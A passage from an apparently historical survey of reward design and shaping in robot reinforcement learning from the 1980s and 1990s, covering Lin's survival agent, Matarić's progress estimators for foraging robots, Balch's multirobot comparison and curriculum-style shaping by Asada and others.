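The designers could not easily have corrected this with a stricter sonar test. OBELIX and its boxes were each about a foot wide, so a box straight ahead could cover much the same front sonars as a wall. The clearest difference appears after contact, when a box moves and a wall does not. Mahadevan and Connell used this difference in the single reward, which excludes steps on which the robot is stuck. To use it for the finder, they would have had to delay the finder's reward until the robot had pushed the object, so the finder would again have had to learn from delayed rewards.

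The finder's average reward of 0.16 includes reward for any approaches to walls, so it doesn't measure how many boxes the robot found. The count of pushing steps is better evidence because it measures the task separately from the finder's reward. It shows that OBELIX did find boxes, but not how many of its other approaches ended at a wall.

### Lin's survival agent

*Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) used a simulation to avoid the limits of a physical robot. The agent moved around a grid of 25 by 25 cells with obstacles, 15 pieces of food and four enemies that tended to chase it. It moved one cell at a time and could sense only the area around it. The agent started each game with 40 units of energy. Each move used one unit, and each piece of food added 15. The game ended when the agent had eaten all the food, met an enemy or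 run out of energy.

Lin gave the agent two goals, to get as much food as possible and to avoid being caught. The reward function was short:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent dies | −1.0 |
| The agent gets a piece of food | 0.4 |
| Anything else | 0 |

He made the food reward smaller than the penalty for death because staying alive was more important. He chose 0.4 after trying several values with one type of agent, because it gave roughly the best performance. In theory, he wrote, the agent should learn to eat without any reward for food, because it would otherwise starve. He added the food reward so that good decisions would be rewarded sooner.

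Lin used a discount factor of γ = 0.9, which made a distant death count for very little. An agent that starts with 40 units of energy and never eats dies on its fortieth move, for a return of −0.9^39, or about −0.016. If it eats one piece of food on its first move and nothing afterwards, it survives until move 55, and the penalty shrinks to about −0.003. Without a food reward, eating that piece would improve the return by only 0.013. The food reward of 0.4 is about 30 times as large, so the agent learned to look for food almost entirely because of that reward rather than the danger of starving.

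The ratio of the food reward to the penalty for dying also determines how much risk the agent should accept. If a game were going to end after the next move anyway, risking death for a piece of food would be worthwhile up to a probability of 2 in 7, where the expected gain of 0.4 × 5/7 equals the expected loss of 1 × 2/7. An agent that could still collect more food should accept less risk, because it has more to lose. If Lin had set the food reward to 1.0, the limit in the last move would have been 1 in 2. He chose 0.4 because it helped the program learn, but the choice also changed what the program was learning to do.

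Lin noted that the algorithm maximised discounted reward, whereas he wanted the agent to get as much food as possible. He thought the two goals were unlikely to differ much with this reward function. He also evaluated the agents by how much food they collected in new environments, not by their reward, so a serious mismatch would have shown up as poor results.

After 300 training games, Lin's best agent collected an average of 12.1 of the 15 pieces of food over 8,000 test games. It got all the food in 39.9 per cent of them, an enemy killed it in 31.9 per cent, and it ran out of energy in 28.2 per cent. The reward may not have caused these failures. Lin usually got all the food when he played the game himself with the same limited view, but unlike the agents, he planned ahead and remembered where he had seen food. He suggested that the agents saw too little to choose the best action and that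 their neural networks may have been too simple to represent the best policy.

### Faster learning with the same reward

Lin also showed that a designer could speed up learning without adding rewards. One method was experience replay, in which the program stores its past experiences and learns from them repeatedly. Another was teaching, in which Lin controlled the agent for two games, collected all the food in each, and let the program replay those games along with its own.

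*Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks* (Lin, 1993) reports gains from experience replay and teaching on one version of the task, with the same rewards throughout. The basic Q-learning agent needed 200 games to average 8 pieces of food. With experience replay it needed 80, and with both replay and teaching it needed 60.

Teaching made more difference for a simulated robot that had to dock with a battery charger. To get a tight connection, the robot had to line up with the charger and drive into it. Early in training, it learned to avoid obstacles, so it also avoided the charger. It did not learn to dock until Lin demonstrated the manoeuvre from one starting position. After four demonstrations it learned quickly.

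The robot succeeded at docking after a demonstration, without any change to the reward function. This suggests that the reward for docking was already high enough and that the untaught robot had not discovered it. Before the demonstration, the robot had settled on a policy that was better than its early collisions but worse than docking.

Lin (1991) reports in *Programming Robots Using Reinforcement Learning and Teaching* that a simulated robot learned three behaviours that together let it navigate and recharge itself, and that a real robot could then use them quite successfully.

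### Were rewards easier to write than programs?

Mahadevan and Connell argued that specifying a reward function is "often much easier" than programming a robot to do the task. Lin made the same argument in 1993, and Smart and Kaelbling still wrote in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots* (2002) that it seems easier to specify what a robot should do and let it learn the details. This was the main practical reason to use reinforcement learning on robots. Neither Mahadevan and Connell nor Lin measured how much effort this saved, but their experiments give some indication.

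The pusher supports the argument best. To code its behavior by hand, a programmer would have to decide how the robot should turn for each pattern of sonar readings as a box begins to rotate. The reward function needed only two conditions, contact and loss of contact, and the robot learned the corrections itself.

The argument is weaker for the other two modules. Mahadevan and Connell had already written a program for finding boxes, and it performed better than the learned module. For unwedging, a programmer could have programmed the robot to turn at random until it was free.

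The designers also had to write more than the reward functions. For OBELIX, they had to divide the task into three parts, decide when each module applied, set the priorities and choose how long each module stayed active. They had to understand the task well enough to know that a robot that can push will eventually get stuck. These decisions outlined a program, and learning filled in the movements. Lin noted in a footnote that designers may also have to choose the learner's inputs and the structure of its neural network, though other ways of programming a robot may require similar work. His survival agent had three different rewards and 145 hand-designed inputs.

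Lin also listed limits of the approach. Some tasks, such as building a map of an unknown environment, are hard to express as rewards and punishments. A robot given a new goal may have to learn a new policy from the beginning, whereas a planning program can use the same methods for many goals.

A reward function is quick to write but slow to check. A programmer can test a new turning rule by running the robot, but a designer who changes a food reward from 0.3 to 0.4 has to retrain the learner to see the effect, and chance makes each training run different. Each of Lin's full experiments, which compared several agents over 300 games, took two days on a workstation. On a physical robot, retraining for each new value takes another 2,000 steps.

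## Matarić's case for many rewards and measures of progress, 1994 to 1997

OBELIX used three learners, each with its own reward function for part of the task. Maja Matarić, a doctoral student of Rodney Brooks at MIT, gave a single learner several rewards at once and treated the choice of rewards as a research problem in itself. In her thesis, *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior* (1994), she noted that researchers seldom discussed the design of reward functions, although it was "perhaps the most difficult aspect" of setting up a reinforcement learning algorithm. She recommended rewarding every goal that the robot could detect and adding measures of progress between goals. She warned against giving rewards only at the end of a task and against putting a designer's knowledge into a reward function without any method.

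### Why one reward was not enough

Matarić called a reward function monolithic if it serves a single high-level goal. The usual example rewards the learner only for reaching that goal, as in Sutton's mazes. She conceded that additional rewards bias what the program can learn, because each contains some of the designer's knowledge. A reward at the goal alone avoids this bias, but in her view it made learning prohibitively difficult, and on robots it "completely debilitates the learner".

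Matarić based her case partly on how long learning takes. She estimated that a problem with only ten bits of state took hundreds of thousands of trials in practice. A robot also has noisy sensors and shares its surroundings with people or other robots, so the same action may have different results each time.

She also thought most robot tasks were unlike mazes. A robot can usually detect some immediate successes, many intermittent ones and a few that come very late. It often also has a rough measure of progress, such as its distance from a target. These measures may be inconsistent or occasionally wrong, but she expected them to speed up learning considerably if designers used them well.

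Her other objection was that robots rarely have only one goal. A robot that collects objects has to avoid collisions constantly, keep out of the way of other robots and sometimes carry an object home. To fit this into one reward function, a designer had to arrange the goals in a sequence and add bits to the state to record which ones the robot had reached. The table of estimates grew with each goal, and the method could not handle goals the robot pursued at the same time.

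Designers were already putting knowledge of the task into their rewards, but Matarić said they usually did so ad hoc. In *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (1996), a two-page summary of her work, she added that reinforcement learning methods leave this knowledge implicit in the reward function. Her own procedure was to list the robot's goals, attach a reward to each, and then look for sensors that could measure progress towards them.

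### The foraging task and its five events

Matarić tested this on a foraging task. Up to four wheeled robots with grippers had to find small pucks in a shared workspace and carry them to a home region. Each robot worked out its position from ultrasound pulses sent by two fixed beacons and used its radio to detect other robots nearby. The workspace was small enough that the robots often got in each other's way.

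Matarić programmed four behaviours in advance, and each robot had to learn only when to use them. The behaviours were safe-wandering (moving about without hitting anything), homing (going to the home region), dispersion (moving away from other robots) and resting (staying still). She also built in three reflexes, which made a robot grasp any puck it detected between its fingers, drop its puck when it reached home, and turn away from obstacles that were too close. She did not have the robots learn these reflexes because the gripper had to react quickly and a robot that learned to avoid obstacles by trial and error could damage itself.

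The robot's situation was described by four yes-or-no conditions: whether it had a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was near, and whether it was night, as set by an internal clock that alternated between days and shorter nights. These made 16 combinations, so with four behaviours the learner's table had 64 entries. OBELIX had more than a million possible entries, so Matarić had made the learning problem far smaller before she chose any rewards.

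A heterogeneous reward function, in her terminology, is a sum of separate rewards, each tied to an event. For foraging she used five events:

| Event | Value | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The robot grasps a puck | p | positive |
| The robot drops a puck at home | g_d | positive |
| The robot drops a puck anywhere else | b_d | negative |
| The robot is at home when the night ends | g_w | positive |
| The robot is anywhere else when the night ends | b_w | negative |

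The event reward R_E is the sum of the values of whichever of the five events have just occurred, or 0 if none has. Matarić's definition gives the signs of these values but not their sizes.

### Two progress estimators

When rewards are given only for events, a robot that has just grasped a puck receives nothing more until it drops the puck, which may be a long time later. Matarić filled this gap with progress estimators, functions that reward or punish the robot according to its measurable progress towards one goal while a behaviour is still running.

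The homing estimator is active whenever the robot carries a puck:

R_H = n if the robot has moved nearer to home, f if it has moved farther away, and 0 otherwise, with n > 0 and f < 0

The intruder-avoidance estimator is active whenever another robot is near:

R_I = m if the distance to the other robot has increased, and n′ otherwise, with m > 0 and n′ < 0

The two functions differ in how they treat a robot that stands still. It receives 0 if it has a puck and no other robot is nearby, but a punishment if it is near another robot.

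The total reward is a weighted sum, R = u R_E + v R_I + w R_H, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

The estimators also control how long a behaviour lasts. A wandering robot might find a puck at any moment, so it never has a clear reason to stop wandering. If an estimator falls below a threshold, the robot ends the current behaviour and chooses again. Matarić wanted this to prevent what she called thrashing, in which a robot repeatedly carries out an unsuitable behaviour. A fixed time limit would have interrupted useful behaviours as well as unsuitable ones.

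Whitehead's external critic also supplied rewards before the learner reached its goal, but that critic had to know which action was best. A progress estimator needs only a measurement, such as the distance to home, though the designer still has to choose the right one. In one example, Matarić suggests punishing a robot that is carrying a puck for as long as it stays near the pile where it found the puck. She says this would encourage homing, but it would equally encourage the robot to carry the puck into the farthest corner. In the experiment she used the distance to home, which distinguishes homing from simply moving away from the pile.

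### A robot that gets home by luck

Matarić used the term fortuitous reward for a reward received when an unsuitable behaviour happens to reach the goal. In her example, a robot wandering with a puck turns to avoid something and ends up in the home region, where it drops the puck and receives the reward. The learner then credits wandering, although the robot succeeded only because it happened to be moving in the right direction.

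The effect depends on how the learner uses its rewards. In Matarić's rule, the table entry A(c, b) for condition c and behaviour b is the sum of all the rewards the robot has received while using b in c. When an event occurs, the robot first tries any behaviour it has not yet tried in its new condition. If it has tried them all, it picks the one with the highest total, and it never chooses at random.

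An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose every total starts at 50, as in Matarić's experiment, delivering a puck is worth 10, and the robot is eight steps from home. On its first trip it wanders home by luck, so the total for wandering rises to 60. On its second trip it tries homing, but another robot gets in its way halfway there. The condition changes before any reward arrives, so the total for homing stays at 50. Suppose dispersion and resting also earn nothing.

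From then on the robot wanders whenever it has a puck and no other robot is near. Each lucky arrival adds another 10, and an unsuccessful trip brings no penalty unless the robot drops its puck on the way. Matarić wrote that such a robot would need repeated trials to discover that its direction mattered, not its wandering. Even repeated trials might not be enough, because her rule for choosing behaviours gives the robot no reason to try homing again.

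With the homing estimator added, a behaviour also gains 1 point for each step towards home and loses 1 for each step away, and the estimator stops it once it has lost 3 points. The lucky trip brings the robot eight steps nearer to home, so wandering earns 8 points from the estimator as well as the 10 for delivery, for a total of 68. The interrupted attempt at homing earns 4 points, for a total of 54, so wandering is still ahead. On later trips, however, wandering often starts in the wrong direction and loses 3 points each time before the estimator stops it. After five such attempts its total is 53, and the robot switches to homing. One uninterrupted trip of eight steps then raises the total for homing to 72.

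With the estimator, the lucky trip still earns as much as a direct one, because the robot regains the points it loses on any detour when it comes back. The correction comes from the times when wandering fails. Matarić wrote that only advance knowledge of which circumstances matter could eliminate chance rewards, but that estimators reduce their impact. In the 1996 summary she says that estimators also make such rewards less probable, which follows from the design, since a robot that has to stop wandering early has fewer opportunities to arrive by luck.

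Detours cancel out only if the reward for a step towards home and the penalty for a step away are equal in size, but Matarić's definition requires only that one be positive and the other negative. If a step towards home earned 2 points and a step away still lost 1, a robot that wandered for 50 steps towards home and 50 steps away would gain 50 points without delivering anything. A direct trip of eight steps would earn 26, including the reward for delivery. The robot would then learn to wander with the puck rather than deliver it, because the sum is not adjusted for how long a behaviour lasts. The 1999 theorem gave designers a general condition for avoiding rewards of this kind.

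### The comparison of three schemes

Matarić compared three ways of teaching the robots to forage. The first used Q-learning and rewarded only delivering a puck to the home region. The second used the plain sum of rewards from all five events, and the third added the two estimators to that sum. She ran 20 trials of each, and made each trial 15 minutes long because most settled after about 10 minutes. She discarded runs in which a sensor failed persistently.

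She measured learning by comparing each robot's preferred behaviour in the 16 conditions with a policy that she had worked out by hand:

| Situation | Day | Night | Day, another robot near | Night, another robot near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No puck, away from home | Wander | Go home | Wander | Wander |
| No puck, at home | Wander | Rest | Disperse | Rest |
| Puck, away from home | Go home | Go home | Go home | Go home |
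| Puck, at home | Wander | Rest | Wander | Rest |

The robots agreed with this policy much more often when they had more sources of reward:

| Rewards | Learning rule | Share of the policy learned | Number of the 16 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery only | Q-learning | At most one third | At most 5 |
| Five events | Plain sum | At least half, about 60 per cent on average | At least 8 |
| Five events and two estimators | Plain sum | At least two thirds | At least 11 |

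Q-learning got only a few conditions right, the same ones from trial to trial, and these had immediate and reliable rewards. With five events the robots learned more, but they tended to keep wandering for too long at the expense of behaviours with delayed rewards, such as homing. Adding progress estimators removed this problem. Learning converged quickly for conditions in which the robot carried a puck, where the homing estimator was active. Learning to find pucks took longer, since no estimator measured progress towards a puck the robot had not yet found.

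Some conditions were hard to learn because they were rare. Night seldom began while a robot was both carrying a puck and avoiding another robot, so robots had few chances to try all four behaviours in that condition. All three schemes also became slower as more robots learned together, and Q-learning slowed the most. Dispersion was the only behaviour that benefited from having more robots, because they got more practice at it.

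Matarić published the approach several times, including in a 1994 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*. *Reinforcement Learning in the Multi-Robot Domain*, her 1997 journal article, presents the event rewards and estimators together as "shaped reinforcement" and as a way to deal with credit assignment, again with four robots that learned to forage.

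### How much the comparison shows

Matarić changed both the rewards and the learning rule between the first scheme and the second, so the improvement could in principle have come from either change. Q-learning passes value back from later situations to earlier ones, while the plain sum credits only the behaviour running when a reward arrives.

She argued that Q-learning's discounting of delayed rewards did not help in this task, because the other robots interrupted each robot so unpredictably that its behaviours followed no useful order. The single reward would probably have failed with the plain sum too. Robots can deliver a puck only when they arrive home with one, so under the plain sum they could have learned from a delivery reward only about the four conditions in which they carry a puck away from home. The change of rewards therefore seems the more likely cause, but Matarić could have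 settled this by running Q-learning with all five events.

The second and third schemes used the same learning rule, but the estimators both supplied additional rewards and stopped behaviours that were making no progress. A robot that stops an unproductive behaviour sooner can try more alternatives in 15 minutes. To separate the two effects, Matarić would have needed another group of robots whose estimators could end a behaviour without changing its total reward.

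The hand-derived policy had some independent support, since Matarić based it on her earlier experiments with programmed foraging robots and tested its performance against alternatives before using it as the standard. But the score counts matching conditions and weights them all equally. A robot that chose at random would match 4 of the 16 on average. One that always wandered would match 6, more than Q-learning did, although it would bring pucks home only by accident. The score is a poor measure of how many pucks a robot would collect, and the published comparison of the three schemes does not report that number.

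The standard was also unfair to the single reward. In four of the 16 conditions the hand-derived policy has the robot rest at home at night, and in a fifth it has a robot without a puck go home at nightfall. A robot rewarded only for deliveries has no reason to do either, and its best policy at night is to keep looking for pucks. Even a perfect learner with that reward could therefore have matched at most 11 of the 16 conditions. One of the five rewarded events was being at home when the night ended, a goal the single reward omitted. Some of the gap between the schemes therefore reflects this difference in goals rather than the delay before the reward.

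The experiment still supports Matarić's practical claim, because her robots learned most of a sensible policy in a quarter of an hour, from real sensors and among other robots that were also learning. It gives weaker support to her claim that a single delayed reward disables a robot completely, because her test had several other disadvantages built in.

### Noise, and rewards that conflict

Matarić pointed out that more rewards should in theory speed up learning, but that noise and errors in the different sources could slow it down in practice. She had good reason to check, because radio delays often gave the robots wrong estimates of their own position and of how close the others were, so both progress estimators sometimes gave rewards or punishments for the wrong thing.

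She found that considerable noise and inconsistency did little harm. The totals for carrying a puck settled quickly and did not tend to oscillate, even though they depended on the faulty position estimates. She explained that an estimator gives rewards throughout a behaviour, so its many smaller rewards outweigh a single false event triggered by a sensor error. This works for occasional errors, but a beacon that consistently reported home in the wrong place would produce consistent false rewards, which averaging over many readings would not correct.

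Conflict between goals is a different problem from noise, and the foraging task tested it only mildly. Matarić had designed the behaviours so that the subgoals were independent and all contributed to foraging. She tried different weights for the three parts of the reward, but none made learning faster or more stable, which did not surprise her because the subgoals were independent. Her robots seldom had to trade one goal against another, unlike Lin's survival agent, which had to weigh food against danger.

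Her formulas nevertheless conflict in two situations. At night the hand-derived policy has robots rest at home even if others are near, but the intruder-avoidance estimator punishes a robot for staying still beside another. When a robot is carrying a puck and another robot stands between it and home, each step forward brings a reward from the homing estimator and a punishment from the intruder-avoidance estimator. The weights should matter there, because they determine whether the robot should keep going or retreat.

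Matarić published one complete table learned by a robot that received all the rewards. It matches the hand-derived policy in 15 of the 16 conditions. The robot learned to rest at night when other robots were near, despite the punishment for standing still. The one mismatch occurs in the daytime, when the robot carries a puck away from home with another robot near. In that condition wandering had a total of 100 and homing 95, but the hand-derived policy prefers homing. Both estimators are active in this condition, so a conflict between them may explain the mismatch. A difference of 5 points in one robot's table could also be due to chance.

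Matarić gave a simpler explanation for conditions in which the totals fluctuated. Near another robot, several behaviours were about equally good, since almost any movement away from that robot earned a reward. She thought that only a more specific measure, based on minimising travel time to the goal, could distinguish between these behaviours. Her robots could not compute that measure reliably from local sensors when other robots were in the way.

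In later work the robots' goals depended more closely on each other. Matarić's 1996 summary describes two six-legged robots that had to push a long box together towards a light. If they did not coordinate, the box went in the wrong direction or out of reach of one of them. Each robot had to learn to keep its end of the box within reach and how to respond to its partner. The summary compares the learned behaviour with a hand-programmed version, but it compares reward schemes only for foraging.

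### Balch's test with one learning rule

A few years later, Tucker Balch at Carnegie Mellon University compared delayed and shaped rewards, using Q-learning for both (Balch 1999, *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*). He trained teams of one to eight simulated robots to collect red and blue objects and deliver each to the bin of its own colour. Nine yes-or-no features described a robot's situation, and the robot chose among six behaviours, such as wandering, approaching the nearest blue object, or carrying an object to the red bin. The resulting table had 3,072 possible entries, 48 times as many as Matarić's, though some of the situations could never occur.

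Balch used three reward functions. The local reward went to a robot when it delivered an object itself. The global reward went to every robot on the team when any of them delivered one. The third was his version of Matarić's shaped reinforcement. It rewarded a robot for picking up an object and for delivering it, punished it for dropping an object outside the bins, and added a progress term that rewarded movement towards the bin and punished movement away from it.

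He made two changes to her design. He left out the intruder-avoidance estimator because all six of his behaviours already steered around other robots. He also replaced her reward of 0 for uneventful steps with a negative one, because he found that Q-learning converged faster when rewards were negative until the task was complete. Koenig and Simmons had shown a similar benefit from penalizing the learner for every step.

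Balch scored each team by the number of objects it delivered in a fixed time, so the score did not depend on the rewards or on a policy he had chosen as correct. Teams with local rewards and teams with shaped rewards performed equally well in the end, and both matched his best hand-programmed team. The shaped teams reached a stable policy soonest. Teams with the global reward collected fewer objects than either.

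This result supports Matarić's claim that intermediate rewards speed up learning. It also shows that the extra rewards did not divert the robots from delivering objects on this task, because a team that learned to collect rewards in some other way would have delivered fewer. But it counts against the idea that a single delayed reward generally makes learning impractical, because Balch's simulated robots learned a larger table from deliveries alone, given hundreds of trials. When he tried the method on one or two physical robots, he used the local reward and trained the policies in simulation before transferring them to the robots. So he did not test whether a physical robot could learn from deliveries in the 15 minutes that Matarić's robots had.

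One explanation for the weak results of the global reward is that robots were often rewarded by chance. With eight equally capable robots, teammates make seven of every eight deliveries for which a robot is rewarded. When the reward arrives, the robot may be wandering or stuck behind an obstacle, and Q-learning credits whatever it was doing. The global reward matches the team's goal exactly, but it gives each robot much less information about its own behaviour than the local reward does.

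Balch was mainly interested in whether rewards make robots on a team behave alike. He grouped robots with similar policies and calculated H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, where p_i is the share of the team in group i. If eight robots all behave the same way, H is 0, and if they form two groups of four, H is 1. Teams with the global reward were the most diverse. Teams with shaped rewards were the least diverse in all but one case. Balch attributed their low diversity to the more uniform guidance each robot received. In foraging, the less diverse teams tended to collect more. He found the opposite relationship in robot soccer, so a reward that leads every robot to the same solution could be a disadvantage there.

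Balch concluded that designers should generally reward the result itself, because such rewards apply to more tasks and contain less of the programmer's bias. But he thought shaped rewards might be better for robots that have to learn quickly.

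## Shaping by a trainer or by easier tasks, 1985 to 2000

The extra rewards in Matarić's and Balch's experiments stayed the same throughout training. Some researchers kept the task's own reward but made the task easier at first. Others raised the standard for a reward as the learner improved, as Skinner had done with animals. Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti wrote a second program that judged their robots at every step. All these methods can speed up learning, but some can teach a robot the wrong behaviour more easily than others.

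### Longer poles and tracks first

In *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985), Selfridge, Sutton and Barto trained the 1983 pole balancer on easy versions of its task before hard ones. The only reward was still a penalty for failure. The program passed a version by keeping the pole up for 10,000 steps, a little over three minutes of simulated time. The researchers then changed the pole or the track and let the program build on what it had already learned. They measured how much training the program needed by its average number of failures before passing.

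| Final task | Failures when starting with the final task | Failures with easier versions first |
|---|---|---|
| Pole ten times as heavy | 86 | 68 + 20 = 88 |
| Pole two-thirds as long and as heavy | 119 | 67 + 6 = 73 |
| Track of 2 metres instead of 4.8 | More than 250 | 64 + 4 + 9 + 5 = 82 |

For the short track, the program had to succeed on a 4.8-metre track before moving to 4, 3 and finally 2 metres. This schedule reduced failures by at least two-thirds compared with starting on the 2-metre track. Training on a light pole before a heavy one brought no similar reduction, because the program failed 68 times while learning to balance the light pole and another 20 times while adapting to the heavy one. Easier versions helped most when the final task was very hard to learn directly.

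Counting failures leaves out the time spent balancing. Every stage ended with a successful run of 10,000 steps, so the short-track schedule included three extra runs, or ten minutes of simulated time. To recover that time, the 168 or more failed trials it avoided would have had to average about 180 steps. Failures may matter more than time with a real cart, because a crash can break it.

Selfridge and colleagues explained the benefit of starting with easier tasks by the "mesa phenomenon", named after the flat-topped hills. When the only feedback is whether the learner failed, most small changes in behaviour don't affect it, so the learner cannot tell which changes would lead to improvement. Training on an easier task first moves the learner to behaviour where small changes do affect the feedback. The designer doesn't need to know what that behaviour looks like, only which tasks are easier.

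In another test, Selfridge and colleagues made the push stronger in one direction than in the other, roughly like tilting the track. A program trained for one tilt did not work well on the opposite one. Further failures corrected it, and after several switches it could balance the pole under both tilts without failing. The earlier training determined where the program started, but the penalty had not changed and still determined which behaviour was best. This correction works only if the learner keeps exploring, as Sutton's changed maze had shown.

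In a final test, they changed the reward by adding a penalty, one tenth as large as the penalty for failure, for keeping the pole within one degree of vertical. The time the pole spent in that range fell from 22 per cent to 8 per cent. When they raised the penalty, the time fell further, but the program also failed more often, because the penalty for hitting the end of the track was now smaller by comparison.

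The discount factor helps to explain this. If the program applied the new penalty at each step and used the 1983 discount factor of 0.95, a permanent penalty of 0.1 would add up to 2, twice the penalty for failing immediately. If the pole was near vertical on 8 per cent of steps, the total would be only about 0.16, so balancing would still be worthwhile. With a penalty ten times as large, the total would be about 1.6, and failing at once would be better.

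### Starting a robot close to the goal

Minoru Asada's group at Osaka University instead changed the robot's starting position. The robot had to shoot a ball into a goal using only images from a television camera mounted on it. According to KAKEN's *1994 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* (1994), an entry in a Japanese database of research grants, the group had by then proposed this method, called Learning from Easy Missions. A later paper, *Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning for Purposive Behavior Acquisition*, compares the method to the shaping of animals.

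Asada, Noda and colleagues (1996), in *Purposive Behavior Acquisition for a Real Robot by Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a robot a reward of 1 when the ball went into the goal and 0 otherwise. They described the camera picture by the position and apparent size of the ball and the goal, and by the angle of the goal. Including extra cases for a ball or goal that was out of view, there were 319 states. Each of the robot's two motors could go forwards, stop or go backwards, which gave nine actions, and the robot repeated an action until the state changed.

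They considered rewarding the robot according to its distance from the goal state, which would have made learning much faster. They decided against it because the robot might settle on a policy that was only locally best. A robot that drove to the goal without the ball, for example, would have to give up some of that reward to go back for it.

Asada and colleagues first rewarded the robot only for goals and started it from random positions. It nearly always left the field without scoring, and it had still not learned the task after a week of computing. They then started it where the goal looked large in its camera image. Once it had learned enough there, they moved the start back to where the goal looked medium-sized, and finally to where it looked small.

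Their rule for moving back used the Q-learning estimates. For the current set of starting states S, they added up the estimates for the best action in each state and measured how much this sum changed over a fixed interval. The start moved back when

ΔQ(S) < α (1 − γ)/γ × Σ max_a Q(s, a)

where the sum on the right runs over all states s in S. With α = 0.25 and γ = 0.9, the values they used in a simple grid, the start moved back when the change fell below about 2.8 per cent of the sum. This rule needs no separate judge of the robot's skill, and it can cope with outcomes that are partly random.

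Asada and colleagues roughly estimated how much a learner gains by starting near the goal, using a chain of k states with m actions in each. In the worst case, a learner that always starts at the far end needs m + m² + … + m^k trials to learn the whole chain. A learner that starts next to the goal, and then starts one state farther back each time it has learned a state, needs m × k. With four actions and ten states, that is 1,398,100 trials against 40. The calculation assumes that the designers know the exact order of the states, and Asada and colleagues conceded that learning would then be unnecessary. It also assumes that the learner's value estimates all start at zero, which Koenig and Simmons had found to cause exponential search times.

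In a simulated grid where a quarter of moves failed, search time grew almost in proportion to the distance from the goal with easy starts, and exponentially without them. The football results were published as learning curves, with no single figure for the saving. The sum of the estimates rose far higher with easy starts than without them. The start moved back after about 1.5 million steps and again after about 4.7 million, which would have taken roughly 14 and 43 hours on the real robot. Even when the start never moved back, the sum came close to that of the full schedule. The robot chose its actions at random during training, so it probably wandered into harder positions anyway.

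They trained the policy in simulation and tested it on the real robot almost 100 times. The robot scored in about 60 per cent of attempts, roughly 20 per cent worse than in simulation, mainly because the real ball often rolled in unexpected directions. Errors in image processing also contributed.

Easy starts are even less likely than easy poles to teach the wrong behaviour. The pole balancer's predictions for a long track were partly wrong for a short one and had to change. But the football robot's task was the same wherever it started, so what it had learned about a position near the goal remained true when it later reached that position from farther away. This is strictly true only if the state includes everything relevant. In Asada's robot, the single state "goal far away" covered a large area, so the robot's estimates for that state depended partly on which parts of the area it had visited.

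The discount factor led the robot to risk earlier shots than some designers might want. With γ = 0.999 it took many steps to make sure of a goal, and with γ = 0.6 it shot at once. Asada and colleagues chose 0.8, which makes a goal scored five state changes sooner worth about three times as much and so favours risking an early shot. In their comparison, the learned policy scored 78.5 per cent of the time and took 56.6 steps on average, while the better of two hand-written controllers scored 98.6 per cent of the time and took 73.2 steps.

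### Changing the physics by degrees

The physics of a task includes properties such as a pole's length and weight. Randløv (2000), in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, made gradual changes to the physics a shaping method in its own right. The learner starts with physics that makes the task easier, and the designer changes it step by step to match the real task.

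A child on a bicycle with stabilisers shows the benefit and the risk of starting with an easier task. The child can practise steering without falling, but can also learn to turn without leaning. That habit causes a fall when the stabilisers come off, and the child has to relearn how to turn. The method therefore depends on the last stage. If the final physics is correct and the learner keeps learning in it, the ordinary reward can correct habits from the earlier stages. If training ends while the simulation is still too easy, the learner may have the best policy for the simulation but not for the conditions in which it will be used.

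Konidaris and Barto point out that making a task gradually harder helps a learner with that task, but the benefit generally does not carry over to a different one. A designer who wants a robot to do several jobs may have to prepare a separate schedule for each.

### A standard that rises

In 1992, Vijaykumar Gullapalli and Andrew Barto came closer to Skinner's procedure by rewarding successive approximations to pressing a key. In this form of shaping, the task and starting position can stay the same while the criterion for a reward becomes stricter.

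In an invented example, a robot finger starts 10 centimetres above a key. At first, any movement that ends within 8 centimetres of the key earns a reward of 1. Each time nine out of ten movements succeed, the limit drops, first to 6 centimetres, then to 4 and 2, until only pressing the key earns a reward. The learner gets frequent rewards at each stage because it has already learned to do almost what that stage requires.

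Because the standard rises, hovering 8 centimetres away soon stops earning the finger a reward, but the learner's estimate of hovering's value falls gradually. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no other rewards, an estimate of 1 takes 22 unrewarded attempts to fall below 0.1. A learner that added up all its past rewards, as Matarić's robots did, would never lower its total for hovering unless hovering also earned a punishment.

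A badly chosen intermediate criterion can still waste a lot of time. For example, it might reward bringing the finger close to the side of the key, where it cannot press. If training reaches the last stage, the mistake shows up there, because the final criterion still defines success and gives no reward for that position.

A trainer can also shape one starting behaviour into several different ones by choosing different criteria. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky, 1997) reports that a mobile robot learned several distinct tasks derived from the same innate behaviour.

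### Dorigo and Colombetti's trainer

Dorigo and Colombetti's *Robot shaping* (1994) reports experiments in simulation and with real robots, mostly on simple reactions to what the robot sensed. They published a book with the same title in 1998. According to Shalizi's 1999 review of the book, *Crawling Towards the Light*, their small mobile robots learned tasks such as following a light, running home when they heard a noise, and finding a light hidden behind an obstacle.

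The trainer was a separate piece of software called the reinforcement program, which rewarded or punished the robot constantly. The robot's control program was a classifier system, a collection of rules that each had a condition, an action and a strength. For example, a rule might be to turn left if the light was on the robot's left. When rules conflicted, the robot usually followed the strongest one.

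A reward from the trainer strengthened the rules that had caused the latest action, and a punishment weakened them. The system passed part of this change back to the rules that had activated those rules. It also used a genetic algorithm to create new rules out of strong ones, so the trainer influenced both which existing rules the robot followed and which new rules it tried.

Dorigo and Colombetti advised designers to divide a complex behaviour into simple ones and train each separately. Shalizi gives the example of a robot that should follow lights but run for shelter when it hears a loud noise. One module learns to follow lights and ignores the noise and the shelter. Another learns to reach the shelter and ignores the lights. A third then learns which of them should control the robot.

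This greatly reduces what each module has to learn. If the light and the shelter could each be in any of 16 directions, a single learner would face 256 combinations, while each separate module would face only 16. The designers could also switch off learning in the first two modules once they worked well enough, so that they stayed fixed while the third learned.

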